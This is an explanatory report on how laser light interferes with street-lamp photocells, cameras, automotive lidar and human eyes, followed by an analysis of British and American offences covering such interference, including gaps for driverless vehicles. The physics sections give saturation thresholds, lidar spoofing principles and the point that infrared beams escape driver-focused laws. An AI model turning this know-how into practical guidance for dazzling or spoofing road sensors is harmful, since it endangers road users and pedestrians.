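# Legal and practical limits on aiming lasers at road infrastructure and automated vehicles

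## How can light interfere with a street light, a camera or a lidar?

Roads and vehicles depend on sensors that respond to light. A photocell switches a street lamp on at dusk and off at dawn. Cameras on poles monitor junctions, and cameras behind windscreens monitor the road ahead. Many automated vehicles (vehicles that drive themselves for at least part of a journey, with no person controlling or monitoring them) also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. External light can disturb all of these devices, and a laser can do so from much farther away than a lamp can. A laser can also dazzle or injure a driver or pedestrian.

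Criminal and road traffic law forbid some ways of pointing a laser, safety standards limit how much laser light may reach an eye, and product rules restrict which lasers shops may sell. Security researchers have tested how lasers affect vehicle sensors.

### Beam width and irradiance

A torch or a headlamp emits light of many wavelengths in many directions, and a reflector gathers part of it into a broad cone. A laser emits a narrow beam of very nearly one wavelength. Its light is also coherent, meaning that the waves keep in step, so a lens can focus the beam to a tiny spot. The narrow beam matters most for interference at a distance. The single wavelength also matters, because many sensors sit behind a filter that passes only a certain band, and a laser within that band loses little light in the filter.

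Three quantities describe a laser beam. Power, in watts or milliwatts, is the light energy the laser emits each second. Irradiance is the power falling on a unit of area, in watts per square metre. Divergence is the angle at which the beam spreads, in milliradians. A beam with a divergence of 1 milliradian widens by 1 millimetre for every metre it travels.

If a 1 milliwatt laser pointer's beam starts 2 millimetres wide and spreads at 1 milliradian, it is 12 millimetres wide after 10 metres. Its irradiance, which is power divided by the area of the spot, is then about 8.8 watts per square metre. After 100 metres the beam is 102 millimetres wide and the irradiance is about 0.12 watts per square metre. At long range, doubling the distance cuts the irradiance to roughly a quarter. A torch that emits 1 watt of light into a 10 degree cone makes a spot more than 17 metres wide at 100 metres. The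 irradiance there is about one thirtieth of the pointer's, although the torch emits a thousand times as much light.

This calculation treats the spot as evenly lit. A real laser beam is brightest in the middle and fades outwards along a bell curve, as NASA's *More About That Flash* (2012) explains. The astronaut Don Pettit wrote the post after amateur astronomers shone a one-watt laser and two 850-watt lamps at the International Space Station while he was aboard. Over the 400 kilometres to the station, a typical 2 millimetre beam widens to about 1 kilometre, and its intensity falls by a factor of about 250 billion. Pettit still saw the light clearly. He also noted that it is hard to keep such a spot on a moving target. The same difficulty applies to a car, where the spot is far smaller.

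Air takes its share too. Haze, rain and fog absorb and scatter light, and the surviving fraction shrinks exponentially with distance.

### Photocells

A photocell is a light sensor joined to a switch. Engineers give its switching levels in lux, a unit that weights each wavelength by how strongly the human eye responds to it. The *Street Lighting Controls Technical Tool Guide* (2024), from the British manufacturer Lucy Zodion, puts bright sunlight at around 10,000 lux, far above the switching levels. Buckinghamshire Council's *Street Lighting Specification* (2024) requires standard lanterns to switch on at 35 lux and off at 18, and lanterns at zebra crossings to switch both on and off at 70. The standard "on" level is higher than the "off" level because older discharge lamps needed minutes to warm up, so the cell switched them on early. The Arizona Department of Transportation sets the levels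 at roughly 16 lux for on and 24 for off, according to its *736 Photo Electric Controls Evaluation Table*.

The sensor measures only how much light reaches it, so a few tens of lux at midnight have the same effect as dawn, whatever the source. Manufacturers have long known that passing headlamps can turn a street lamp off, which they call "nuisance switching", and the usual remedy is a delay. ADOT requires 2 to 5 seconds, expressly so that transient light focused on the control does not turn the lamps off at night. Buckinghamshire Council requires 10 to 20 seconds. A delay prevents switching by passing headlamps but not by a steady source. PetaPixel's *A Laser Can Turn Off Streetlights That Interfere With Your Astrophotography* (2015) reported that Pettit had used a laser to turn off a lamp near his own house.

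A photocell may control a single lamp or a whole circuit, so the wiring determines how much road goes dark. Lucy Zodion recommends one photocell per lamp so that a single failure cannot darken a street. The Arizona table also requires the control to fail in the "on" position, so a broken photocell should leave the lamp on. A working photocell still switches the lamp off if it receives other light that has the same effect as daylight.

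### Cameras

A camera lens focuses the light from each direction onto its own spot on an image sensor, which is a grid of pixels. During the exposure, each pixel turns arriving light into electrons and stores them, and the electronics then convert the charge into a number. A pixel can hold only so much charge. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) uses a sensor whose pixels hold 25,500 electrons each. Once a pixel is full, or saturated, any excess is lost, so a pixel that receives a thousand times too much light gives the same reading as one that is just full.

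The irradiance that saturates a pixel follows from a short formula:

I_sat = (e_sat × h × c) / (λ × t × a × Q)

Here e_sat is the number of electrons a pixel can hold, h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light, λ the wavelength, t the exposure time, a the area of the pixel and Q the fraction of arriving photons that yield an electron. With the values Peng and colleagues list for their camera, green light saturates a pixel at about 0.02 watts per square metre on the sensor. Their exposure of a tenth of a second is long for a moving vehicle, and an exposure ten times shorter would raise the threshold tenfold. Even so, the threshold is low, and the beam can be weaker still when it reaches the lens, because the lens collects light over its whole opening and concentrates it on a few pixels.

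The beam also spoils the picture well beyond those pixels, because dirt, grease and scratches on a lens or windscreen scatter it and produce halos, streaks and haze, known together as lens flare. A clean windscreen is safer because it scatters less light.

Destroying a silicon image sensor typically takes between a million and a billion times as much light as saturating it. These are general figures, not measurements on particular car cameras. People have reported ruined consumer cameras after laser shows, so some lasers can reach the damage threshold.

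### Lidar

A lidar supplies its own light. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes its main parts: a laser, optics that shape the outgoing beam and focus the returning light, a photodetector, electronics that calculate distance, and a scanning system that steers the beam horizontally and vertically. Most lidars use infrared light, as *Midinfrared Semiconductor Photonics* (2025) notes, and its shorter wavelength gives them much finer detail than radar.

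The commonest automotive type sends out pulses a few nanoseconds long and times the echo. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, gives the basic equation:

R = ½ × c × τ

R is the distance to the object, c is the speed of light and τ is the round-trip time. An echo that arrives after one microsecond comes from an object 150 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The lidar repeats the measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of points from which software picks out cars and pedestrians.

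The echo is faint because a matt surface scatters light over a whole hemisphere, and the share that enters the receiver falls with the square of the distance. By Guo's equations, if a dark surface 100 metres away reflects a tenth of the light, a receiver with an opening of 10 square centimetres collects about three billionths of the pulse. The detector must therefore be very sensitive, and able to distinguish the echo from reflected sunlight. In the designs Guo analyses, a circuit records an arrival whenever the signal crosses a threshold. He sets this threshold at five times the background noise, so that noise alone crosses it in fewer than three in ten million comparisons.

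Light can interfere with this method in two ways. Strong outside light raises the noise and can hide the true echo. A pulse from another source can also cross the threshold, making the circuit record an object that is not there. Engineers call this spoofing when it is deliberate. Some lidars record the shape of the returning signal as well as the moment of crossing, which gives software more data to check.

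Frequency-modulated lidar emits a continuous beam whose frequency sweeps up or down, mixes the echo with the outgoing light and calculates the distance from the difference in frequency. Guo writes that background light and interference from other devices do not affect its performance, because such light is not coherent with the lidar's own. That is a good reason to expect resistance to stray light, but it is not enough to determine what a laser built to imitate the signal could do.

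### The human eye and infrared light

The eye also focuses light onto a small spot on the retina, but it responds only to wavelengths between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres. Near-infrared light, just beyond the red end of that range, still reaches the retina. The University of Essex's *Lasers and laser pointers safety* gives 400 to 1,400 nanometres as the range in which a laser can damage the retina. A person in an invisible beam sees no flash that would make them blink or look away.

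Many automotive lidars work at 905 nanometres, within the range of wavelengths that can damage the retina, while others work at 1,550 nanometres, outside that range. Safety standards therefore set a higher maximum permissible exposure, the most light allowed to reach the eye, at 1,550 nanometres.

Several sensors respond to light that people cannot see, and lidar detectors are designed to. Cameras and photocells usually use silicon, which responds to wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres unless a filter blocks them. An unfiltered camera can therefore detect a beam at 905 nanometres but not one at 1,550. Photocells vary in how closely their response matches human vision. Lucy Zodion rates the match as only moderate for unfiltered photodiodes and excellent for properly filtered sensors. Infrared light can therefore disturb a vehicle's sensors without dazzling or distracting anyone inside,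 which matters for any law worded in terms of the effect on a driver.

### Four effects

Dazzle is a temporary loss of vision in a person, or of usable image in a camera. The University of Nottingham warns in its safety guidance that even brief exposure to a laser pointer produces a bright flash and is likely to cause temporary loss of vision. Flash blindness can last from a few seconds to a few minutes, according to the University of Essex (2014). A driver blinded for three seconds at 30 miles an hour would travel about 40 metres.

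A false signal is a wrong reading that looks normal. For example, a street lamp's light sensor may register daylight at midnight and switch the lamp off, or a lidar's point cloud may show an object that isn't there. A false signal has no visible sign like the white patch that often lets software recognise a dazzled camera.

Laser light can cause lasting damage to the retina or a sensor, but this takes much more light than dazzle does. Labels don't reliably show which lasers can cause such damage. Public Health England's *Laser radiation* warns that some pens described as toys are powerful enough to harm the eye.

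Distraction affects only people, and it takes less light than any other kind of interference. The UK government's *Government response to the call for evidence on laser pointers* found no recorded case of a pointer on the ground damaging a pilot's sight, because the beam is too wide and weak by the time it reaches an aircraft. It identified distraction as the danger and did not exempt pointers below 1 milliwatt. The finding does not fully apply to roads, where a driver may be only metres from the laser.

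| Target | Dazzle | False signal | Lasting damage | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocell | No image to lose | Yes: light at night registers as daylight | Possible in principle | No |
| Camera | Yes | Sometimes, if software misreads a bright spot or flare | Yes, far above the level for dazzle | No |
| Lidar | A similar effect: strong light hides true echoes | Yes: a foreign pulse registers as an echo | Possible in principle | No |
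| Person | Yes | Not in this sense | Yes | Yes |

### Threat models and the limits on an attacker

A sensor error does not always change how a vehicle drives. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving cars, drones and other robots, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress that an error matters only if it survives the later stages of processing. Before it brakes or steers, the vehicle may compare lidar with camera images, track objects over many frames and predict their movement, and each of these steps can filter out a false reading.

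Vehicle makers therefore need a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, what equipment and access they would have, and what they would be trying to achieve. A teenager with a laser pointer on a footbridge belongs in a different threat model from a funded team that has bought the same lidar the vehicle uses and studied it for months. Zhang and colleagues also record how much an attacker must know about the vehicle's internal design for each attack to work, since an attack that requires access to the maker's software is less of a concern on public roads.

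Three kinds of limits apply to people who aim lasers at road infrastructure or automated vehicles. Legal limits are prohibitions backed by penalties. They work by influencing a person's choices, so they do not stop someone who expects to escape punishment or does not care about it.

Laser safety limits include the maximum permissible exposure and the laser classes, which grade products from Class 1 (safe in reasonably foreseeable use) to Class 4 (able to injure eyes and skin). Manufacturers, shops and researchers must follow these limits. An attacker can ignore them, at some risk to their own eyes, but may find a strong laser harder to buy. The limits also affect the available evidence, because a research team that keeps its beam safe for bystanders may never test the powers that a reckless person would use.

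Every attacker faces physical limits. The beam spreads, fog weakens it, a lorry can block it, and the target moves. A filter or a delay in the sensor makes an attack harder still. Attackers with more money can buy better optics and steadier tracking, which ease these limits but don't remove them. A vehicle maker can leave a physically impossible attack out of every threat model, but can leave out one that is possible and illegal only for people whom the law would deter.

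## Is it legal to aim a laser at a street light, a traffic signal or a roadside camera?

Don Pettit used a laser to darken the street lamp near his house so that he could see the stars better. The effect was temporary and did no damage. PetaPixel told readers to check whether the trick was safe and legal where they lived. Its writer thought it could be a very bad idea on a busy street, but might affect nobody at the end of a cul-de-sac with a single lamp.

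No British statute deals specifically with lasers and street lamps. The Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 covers only beams directed at vehicles, air traffic facilities or people providing air traffic services, so a prosecutor in England would have to rely on general offences against endangering road users or damaging property. American law varies by state, and it protects traffic signals much more clearly than street lamps.

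### Causing danger to road users

In England and Wales the main offence is section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, which carries up to seven years in prison. It covers a person who intentionally does any of these things:

- causes anything to be on or over a road;
- interferes with a motor vehicle, trailer or cycle;
- interferes, directly or indirectly, with traffic equipment.

The act is an offence only if the person has no lawful authority or reasonable cause and the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person.

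Traffic equipment includes "anything lawfully placed on or near a road by a highway authority". It also includes traffic signs that others have lawfully put up, and fences, barriers and lights placed at roadworks or under police instructions. A county council's street lamp and a traffic signal therefore both qualify. Coverage is less certain when someone else installed the equipment. Parish councils, which are not highway authorities, own some of the lamps in English villages. Police equipment counts only if it is a fence, a barrier, a light or a traffic sign, so a camera that the police put up might not be protected.

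The Act does not define "interferes", but shining a light at equipment probably counts, even if it leaves no mark. The words "directly or indirectly" suggest that the offence does not require physical contact. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend law reform in Britain, wrote in *Automated Vehicles* (2022) that section 22A would cover using lasers to confuse a vehicle's lidar, if this were obviously dangerous. Their opinion does not bind a court, and no reported judgment appears to apply the section to light.

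"Dangerous" means a danger of injury to anyone on or near a road, or of serious damage to property there. Nobody has to be hurt. The accused must intend the interference but need not intend or notice the danger. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v D* (2006), a case about placing something on a road, the High Court asked whether the danger would be obvious to a reasonable bystander, motorist or not. A defendant therefore cannot argue that only an experienced driver would have recognised the risk.

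The court also takes account of what the accused actually knew, which could matter for equipment that serves automated vehicles. A passer-by may not know what a grey box on a pole does, and would see no danger in aiming a laser at it. If the accused chose the box because vehicles depend on it, the court would add that knowledge to the reasonable person's. The two Commissions consider the definition of traffic equipment wide enough to include infrastructure outside an automated vehicle that the vehicle needs in order to operate.

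Lawful authority protects a council engineer who covers a photocell to test it. The Commissions say reasonable cause protects people who have no formal permission but whose conduct should not be criminal. Wanting to photograph the stars would be a weak excuse for turning off the street lights at a junction.

Section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which was not yet in force in May 2026, would add a section 22B to the 1988 Act, with a heavier maximum penalty of 14 years in prison. It would apply where a section 22A offence causes an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures another person. Interfering with either a traffic signal or the vehicle itself could meet this test.

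### Damage that leaves no mark

Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person who intentionally or recklessly destroys or damages someone else's property without lawful excuse commits an offence, even if they put nobody in danger. A laser that burns out a camera's image sensor clearly damages the camera. Someone who meant only to dazzle it could still be guilty if they knew they might damage it and unreasonably took that risk. It is much less clear whether a lamp has been damaged if it works perfectly a minute later.

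English courts have often accepted that damage can be reversible. In *Hardman v Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset* (1986), water-soluble paint on a pavement counted as damage. In *A v R* (1978), the court found that spit on a raincoat was not damage because it came off easily and left the coat neither imperfect nor inoperative. *Roe v Kingerlee* (1986), a case about mud on the wall of a police cell, established that whether something counts as damage is a question of fact and degree. *Criminal Damage*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, treats it as sufficient that the property's "value or usefulness" to its owner is impaired.

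Taken literally, that test covers a street lamp switched off at night, since the lamp is useless while it is off. The cases behind the test give that reading less support. The High Court of Australia reviewed them in *Grajewski v Director of Public Prosecutions (NSW)* (2019), because New South Wales had based its offence on the English Act. Paul Grajewski, a protester, had harnessed himself to a ship loader at a coal terminal. The machine stood idle for about two hours, although he had not altered it. A local court convicted him and fined him 1,000 Australian dollars. The High Court quashed the conviction, holding that damage requires some alteration to the physical integrity of the property, even if temporary.

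Four of the judges found such an alteration in each of the English cases that had used the wider test:

- In *Fisher*, a stick blocked the feed pipe of a boiler.
- In *Whiteley*, a hacker rearranged magnetic particles on computer discs.
- In *Fiak*, a prisoner soaked a blanket and flooded police cells.
- In *Henderson and Battley*, the defendants dumped about 30 lorry-loads of soil and rubble on a cleared building site.

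The building-site case was the hardest to explain this way, because the English court upheld the convictions without requiring proof that the land underneath had changed.

A prosecutor could argue that light also causes a physical change in a photocell, by moving electrons and opening a switch, and *Whiteley* shows that an invisible change can be enough to count as damage. But daylight causes the same change every morning without harming the photocell. On the Australian reasoning, using light to switch off a lamp is not damage. An English court would be free to disagree, and none appears to have decided the point.

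Spoiling a digital camera's recording without harming the sensor would probably not be criminal damage if a court regarded the camera as a computer. Under section 10(5) of the 1971 Act, changing a computer's contents counts as damage only if it impairs the computer's physical condition.

### Why the Law Commissions left infrastructure alone

Section 25 of the 1988 Act makes it an offence to tamper with the brakes or other mechanism of a motor vehicle on a road. During the Commissions' review, some respondents wanted to extend this offence to the infrastructure that automated vehicles rely on, such as networks and beacons. When the Commissions consulted on the idea, 86% of respondents saw merit in it. Highways England, which then ran the motorways, was among those who doubted it was needed, and the Bar Council argued that existing offences already covered the problem.

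The Commissions agreed with the sceptics. They reasoned that section 22A in England and Wales, and the common law in Scotland, cover dangerous interference. Criminal damage covers harm to the equipment, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised access to software. The only conduct left would be too minor to count as damage and not dangerous enough for section 22A, such as splashing mud on a road sign. The Commissions did not think it appropriate to make such behaviour a crime.

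What legally counts as damage is uncertain, since mud on a cell wall has qualified. Temporarily interfering with a light is less like damage than mud is, because nobody has to clean anything afterwards.

The Computer Misuse Act is also better suited to hacking than to laser use, because aiming a beam at a sensor gives nobody access to software. The Act separately prohibits unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a computer, and it does not define "computer". A modern speed camera contains a computer, so a prosecutor could try this offence against someone who dazzled the camera, but a simple photocell is not a computer in any ordinary sense.

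### Putting out a lamp in London

London has an older offence that requires neither damage nor danger. Section 54 of the *Metropolitan Police Act 1839* makes it an offence to "wilfully and unlawfully extinguish the light of any lamp" in a thoroughfare or public place. The maximum fine is level 2, currently £500. The law dates from the time of oil and gas lamps, but its wording doesn't limit it to flames.

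The word "unlawfully" may require more than the absence of permission. The offence must also take place in a thoroughfare or public place, and the Act does not make clear whether the person or the lamp must be there. Someone who aimed a laser from a bedroom window could argue that they had done nothing in the street.

The *Town Police Clauses Act 1847* once contained an almost identical offence for many other towns, but it applied only if the act obstructed, annoyed or endangered residents or passengers. Parliament removed it for England and Wales in May 2015 as part of a wider deregulation. A photographer who switches off a lamp on a quiet street may therefore be committing an offence in Croydon but not in Canterbury.

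### Scotland

Section 22A does not apply in Scotland, where the nearest equivalent is the common law offence of culpable and reckless conduct. This offence covers acts that endanger the public in the face of obvious risks or with utter disregard for the consequences, even if no one is injured. In *MacPhail v Clark* (1983), a court convicted a farmer who had set fire to a field for a legitimate purpose and then did nothing as smoke drifted across a road, where two vehicles collided. The case suggests that indirectly reducing drivers' visibility can be enough for a conviction.

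Scotland also has an offence of malicious mischief, which is broader than English criminal damage because economic loss can take the place of physical damage. In the leading case, *HMA v Wilson* (1984), the accused allegedly pressed an emergency stop button at a power station. The turbine stopped generating electricity, and the company lost a substantial sum. The High Court of Justiciary held by a majority that this loss was sufficient. Aiming a laser at a photocell is similar, since in both cases someone operates a working control without permission.

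A later case about a camera, *Bett v Hamilton* (1998), had the opposite outcome. The accused allegedly used a pole to turn a bank's surveillance camera away from a particular area. Prosecutors planned to show that repositioning the camera had cost money, but the court held that the charge did not describe the crime of malicious mischief. Dazzling a camera for a few minutes would interfere with it even less than turning it away.

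The Sheriff Appeal Court had a chance to clarify the law on temporary damage in *PF Glasgow v Catriona Roberts and Hannah Taylor*, decided in September 2026. A sheriff had acquitted the respondents, who had sprayed water-based paint on a glass building at Glasgow University. One of the three appeal judges would have convicted them because he considered temporary damage to be damage. The other two disagreed with convicting, so the acquittals stood. One of those two, Appeal Sheriff Shead, thought it unnecessary to decide whether the paint had caused damage, because the prosecution had not properly challenged the sheriff's finding on intention.

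### Traffic signals and street lamps in the United States

Congress has passed a specific law on traffic signals because some of them are designed to respond to light. An approaching fire engine or ambulance can request a green light by flashing a lamp at an optical receiver at the junction. In the early 2000s, companies began selling imitation transmitters to motorists, and in 2005 Congress prohibited their unauthorised use.

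Section 39 of title 18 of the United States Code defines a traffic signal preemption transmitter as any mechanism that can change a signal's phase time or sequence. Unauthorised use carries up to six months in prison, and selling a transmitter to someone not entitled to use it carries up to a year. The law exempts emergency, transit and maintenance services, among others. Because the definition depends on what the mechanism can do, it would cover a laser that changed the signal just as it would cover a lamp that did.

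The section does not cover a laser that only makes the red light hard to see, because the signal's timing would not change. Its definition also does not include street lamps or enforcement cameras.

State laws fill some of these gaps. Section 21464 of the California Vehicle Code prohibits defacing, injuring, removing or shooting at an official traffic control device without authority. It also bans the unauthorised use of any device, including a mobile infrared transmitter, that can send a signal to interrupt or change the sequence of a traffic signal. Texas has similar bans on preemption devices and on altering or injuring traffic control devices. These laws protect equipment that regulates, warns or guides traffic, so they probably do not cover an ordinary street lamp, which helps drivers to see but does not direct them.

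For a lamp, a state prosecutor would more likely charge a property offence. In Texas, criminal mischief includes tampering with someone's property in a way that causes financial loss or substantial inconvenience to the owner or another person. In New York, it is an offence to tamper with another person's property with intent to cause substantial inconvenience. A more serious offence applies when someone tampers with utility property intending to cause a substantial interruption of a public service, and does cause one. Electricity companies own many American street lamps, so that offence might apply, but one dark lamp is hardly a substantial interruption. It is also unclear whether shining a light counts as tampering, and there appears to be no reported decision about a photocell.

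### Devices that jam police speed guns

The clearest American restrictions on aiming light at enforcement equipment concern police lidar. A lidar speed gun sends infrared pulses at a car and calculates its speed from the changing distance. A jammer on the car sends light back to keep the gun from getting a reading.

California prohibits vehicles from carrying any device that is designed to interfere, or capable of interfering, with the radar, laser or other electronic equipment police use to measure speed. It also restricts the purchase, possession and sale of jammers. Texas bans the use of devices that interfere with police radar or laser equipment. Several other states have similar laws, but there is no nationwide ban on lidar jammers.

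Federal law on radio jamming does not cover the jamming of lidar. Section 333 of title 47 of the United States Code prohibits wilful interference with the radio communications of stations that are licensed, authorised or operated by the federal government. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the ban, defines radio waves as electromagnetic waves with frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz. Infrared light at 905 nanometres has a frequency of about 331,000 gigahertz, roughly 110 times that limit. Jamming a police radar can therefore break the federal law, but jamming a lidar does not, whether the police are using it or it is fitted to an automated vehicle. Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 has the same upper limit of 3,000 gigahertz.

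The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates laser products in the United States to protect people from radiation. Its performance standard sets requirements for manufacturers, such as emission limits, safety features and labels. A jammer containing a laser must meet that standard, but the standard does not prohibit jamming itself. The standard does not apply to a jammer that uses light-emitting diodes, because that is not a laser product.

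Britain has no equivalent of California's ban on jammers, but a driver who uses one to avoid a speeding prosecution can commit the common law offence of perverting the course of justice. That offence depends on the driver's purpose, so it would not normally apply to someone who dazzled a speed camera by accident.

### Ordinary bright light

Most of these offences apply equally to a laser and a powerful torch. Section 22A depends on interference and danger, and the American laws on signals depend on what a device can do. Criminal damage and malicious mischief depend on the harm done. The light source matters mainly under laws written for lasers, such as the 2018 British Act and the FDA's standard.

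A prosecutor would still find intent easier to prove with a laser than with headlamps or a torch. Passing headlamps can switch off a street lamp without the driver intending it, and a torch has many innocent uses near a road. Holding a narrow beam on a photocell for longer than its built-in delay is strong evidence of intent.

### A quiet lane, a busy crossing, a signal and a camera

Section 22A would probably not apply to a person who switched off a lamp on an empty country lane. Many rural roads are unlit, and some councils turn their lamps off late at night to save money, so a reasonable bystander might see no obvious danger. The section could apply if the accused knew that people walked home along the lane, or that someone had left a skip beneath the lamp. In Scotland, a prosecutor might struggle to show economic loss, because a lamp uses almost no electricity when off. In Texas, a prosecutor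 would have to prove loss or substantial inconvenience, which would be easier if the owner had sent out a repair crew.

A lamp over a busy zebra crossing is a much clearer case. Drivers need to see people stepping off the kerb, and a bystander would recognise the danger of sudden darkness. Buckinghamshire Council requires crossing lamps to switch on earlier in the evening than standard lamps, which would support the prosecution. If a parish council owned the lamp, section 22A might not apply, but a prosecutor could consider a charge of public nuisance, which includes recklessly creating a risk of serious harm to the public. Many American states have an offence of reckless endangerment, which applies regardless of who owns the lamp.

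Traffic signals have the strongest protection. In England they count as traffic equipment, and a false green light or an unreadable red one is obviously dangerous. In the United States, section 39 applies if the laser changes the signal's timing or sequence. If the laser only makes the signal hard to read, state offences such as reckless endangerment are more likely to apply.

It is less clear which offence covers blinding an enforcement camera. Section 22A may not apply to a speed camera, because blinding one does not directly endanger anyone and a court might not accept that drivers would obviously go faster as a result. Criminal damage is also doubtful if the sensor survives. The most likely English charge is perverting the course of justice, provided the person meant to prevent a prosecution. Blinding a motorway camera that operators use to find stopped vehicles could delay the warning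 to approaching traffic, so someone who knew what the camera was for would be much more likely to commit an offence under section 22A.

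## Is it legal to aim a laser at a vehicle, and does it matter if nobody is driving?

Britain has a specific offence of aiming a laser at a vehicle. It protects the person in control, so it covers a beam that dazzles a lorry driver but not one that blinds the sensors of an empty robotaxi. In the robotaxi case, a prosecutor would need a broader offence, and most of those are either harder to prove or carry a much lighter penalty. In the United States the law varies by state, and several state laser laws also protect people but not machines.

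### The Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018

The *Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018* makes it an offence to shine or direct a laser beam towards a vehicle that is moving or ready to move, if the beam dazzles or distracts "a person with control of the vehicle" or is likely to do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The Act defines a laser beam as coherent light from a device of any kind. Torches, headlamps and ordinary LEDs do not produce coherent light, so blinding a driver with a powerful torch is not this offence. The definition covers lasers of any power or purpose, including cat toys, builder's levels and the lidars on automated vehicles, which sweep laser pulses over other traffic throughout a journey. Lidar operators stay within the law because drivers cannot see the pulses.

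"Vehicle" covers anything used for travel by land, water or air, so cyclists and train drivers have the same protection as motorists. A motor vehicle with its engine or motor running counts as ready to move. This rule fits electric vehicles less well than petrol ones, because an electric motor does not turn while the car stands still. But a robotaxi waiting at the kerb for its next passenger is probably ready to move in the ordinary sense.

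The prosecution does not have to prove that the accused meant to dazzle anyone, or that the beam did so. The accused has a defence if they had a reasonable excuse, as a stranded walker signalling to a rescue helicopter surely would. They also have a defence if they did not intend to point the beam at the vehicle and took every reasonable precaution against doing so. For either defence, the accused need only produce enough evidence to raise it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

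The offence has applied throughout Great Britain since July 2018. In Northern Ireland it applied first to aircraft and vessels, and the Act left the Secretary of State to set the start date for road vehicles.

Even when someone is driving, the offence does not cover every laser attack on the car. An infrared beam can blind a lidar or camera without the driver seeing it. If the car then braked sharply or sounded an alarm, a prosecutor could argue that the beam had indirectly distracted the driver. But the Act requires the beam itself to dazzle or distract the driver, or be likely to, which more naturally describes light that the driver sees.

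### Who has control of a car that drives itself?

The larger gap is that the offence would not apply to an automated vehicle without a person in control, as the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noted in a footnote to their 2022 report. They did not recommend amending the 2018 Act, and Parliament did not change its wording when it passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. How much the gap matters depends on who counts as having control.

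A driver using driver assistance has control of the vehicle for the purposes of the 2018 Act. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), in the government's explanatory notes to the 2024 Act, states that such a driver remains responsible for exercising proper control of the vehicle. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi does not have control, even if they can press a button to request that the car pull over. Dazzling that passenger might be an assault, but it would not breach the 2018 Act.

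The hardest case is the "user-in-charge", a new legal role for the person in the driving seat of a car that drives itself for part of a journey. Part 2 of the 2024 Act defines this person as someone who is in a position to control the vehicle "but is not controlling it". On that definition alone, the 2018 Act would not protect them. However, section 49 of the 2024 Act requires courts to treat the user-in-charge as the driver, and as driving, for the purposes of any enactment. A prosecutor could argue that someone who is legally driving is in control. The defence could answer that the word "driver" does not appear in the 2018 Act, and that section 49 exists mainly to preserve the user's duties, such as insurance.

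The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, since the user-in-charge may have to take over at short notice, which a dazzled person could not do safely. Section 49 was still not in force at the start of 2026. Section 50 would let ministers make regulations clarifying how existing traffic law applies to users-in-charge. This could settle the question where there is a user-in-charge, but not for vehicles without one.

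Whether a remote operator has control of a vehicle depends on what they do. Nothing in the road vehicle offence requires the person with control to be inside the vehicle, so someone who steers a car from a distant office probably qualifies. The laser light would never reach their eyes, but it could still distract them by suddenly turning the camera picture white. The 2024 Act gives a company that only oversees a driverless journey general responsibility for detecting and resolving problems, but an employee who watches twenty cars and occasionally suggests a route does not control any of them in the ordinary sense.

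The 2018 Act is worded differently for aircraft. It protects anyone on board who is controlling the aircraft or monitoring its control, so a pilot watching the autopilot is fully protected. If the same words applied to cars, they would cover a safety driver watching the road from behind the wheel during a trial. They would not cover a user-in-charge, because under the 2024 Act a vehicle drives itself only if nobody needs to monitor it. The aircraft wording is also narrower in that it protects only people "on the aircraft", which leaves out a drone pilot on the ground.

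### Dangerous interference

Section 22A, the English offence of causing danger to road users, fills part of this gap because it doesn't require anyone to be driving. The Commissions thought the offence covered both blocking a vehicle's sensor and confusing its lidar with a laser. Its maximum sentence is seven years, which is longer than under the 2018 Act.

The section 22A offence is harder to prove, though, because it requires intentional interference and an obvious danger, whereas under the 2018 Act the prosecution need only show a likely distraction. Blinding a car travelling at 60 miles an hour on a motorway is obviously dangerous, but blinding one moving slowly along a residential street may not be, especially if the public expects automated cars to stop safely when something goes wrong. A manufacturer whose cars reliably do so could therefore make the offence harder to prove.

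The *Road Traffic Act 1988* prohibits interfering with traffic equipment "directly or indirectly", but those words do not appear in the part about motor vehicles. A defendant could therefore argue that interference with a vehicle must be direct. That argument would probably fail if the beam hit the car's sensor. It is stronger if someone projects a false image onto the road ahead and the car's system misinterprets it.

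Scotland's offence of culpable and reckless conduct does not depend on anyone being at the wheel either.

The Commissions recommended the more serious offence in section 22B, which covers interference that leads to a death or serious injury. Of those who responded to the proposal, 91% agreed. The firm Nova Modus objected that a special punishment for tampering with automated vehicles was unfair. The Commissions saw merit in this and urged the government to consider conventional vehicles too, but Parliament limited the offence to authorised automated vehicles.

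It applies only if the interference makes the vehicle commit a "traffic infraction", meaning anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a human driver did it. Suppose a spoofed lidar makes a car brake for an object that is not there, and a motorcyclist hits the car from behind. A human driver who brakes hard for no reason may be guilty of careless driving, but one who brakes hard for what looks like a child in the road is not. A court would have to decide which of these drivers to compare the car with, and whether the 14-year maximum applies could depend on that decision.

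Until section 22B takes effect, a prosecutor would probably charge a death in England as manslaughter. *R v Meeking* (2012) is a precedent. A passenger had killed the driver by pulling on the handbrake of a moving car, and the Court of Appeal upheld a manslaughter conviction based on section 22A. Legal commentators criticised the decision because section 22A does not require the accused to notice the danger, which is a low threshold for so serious a crime. That criticism was one reason the Commissions wanted a separate offence.

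### Can light tamper with a car?

Section 25 of the 1988 Act makes it an offence to tamper with a vehicle's brakes or other mechanism, even if this causes no danger or damage. It could therefore apply to the slow car in the residential street, where a charge under section 22A might fail.

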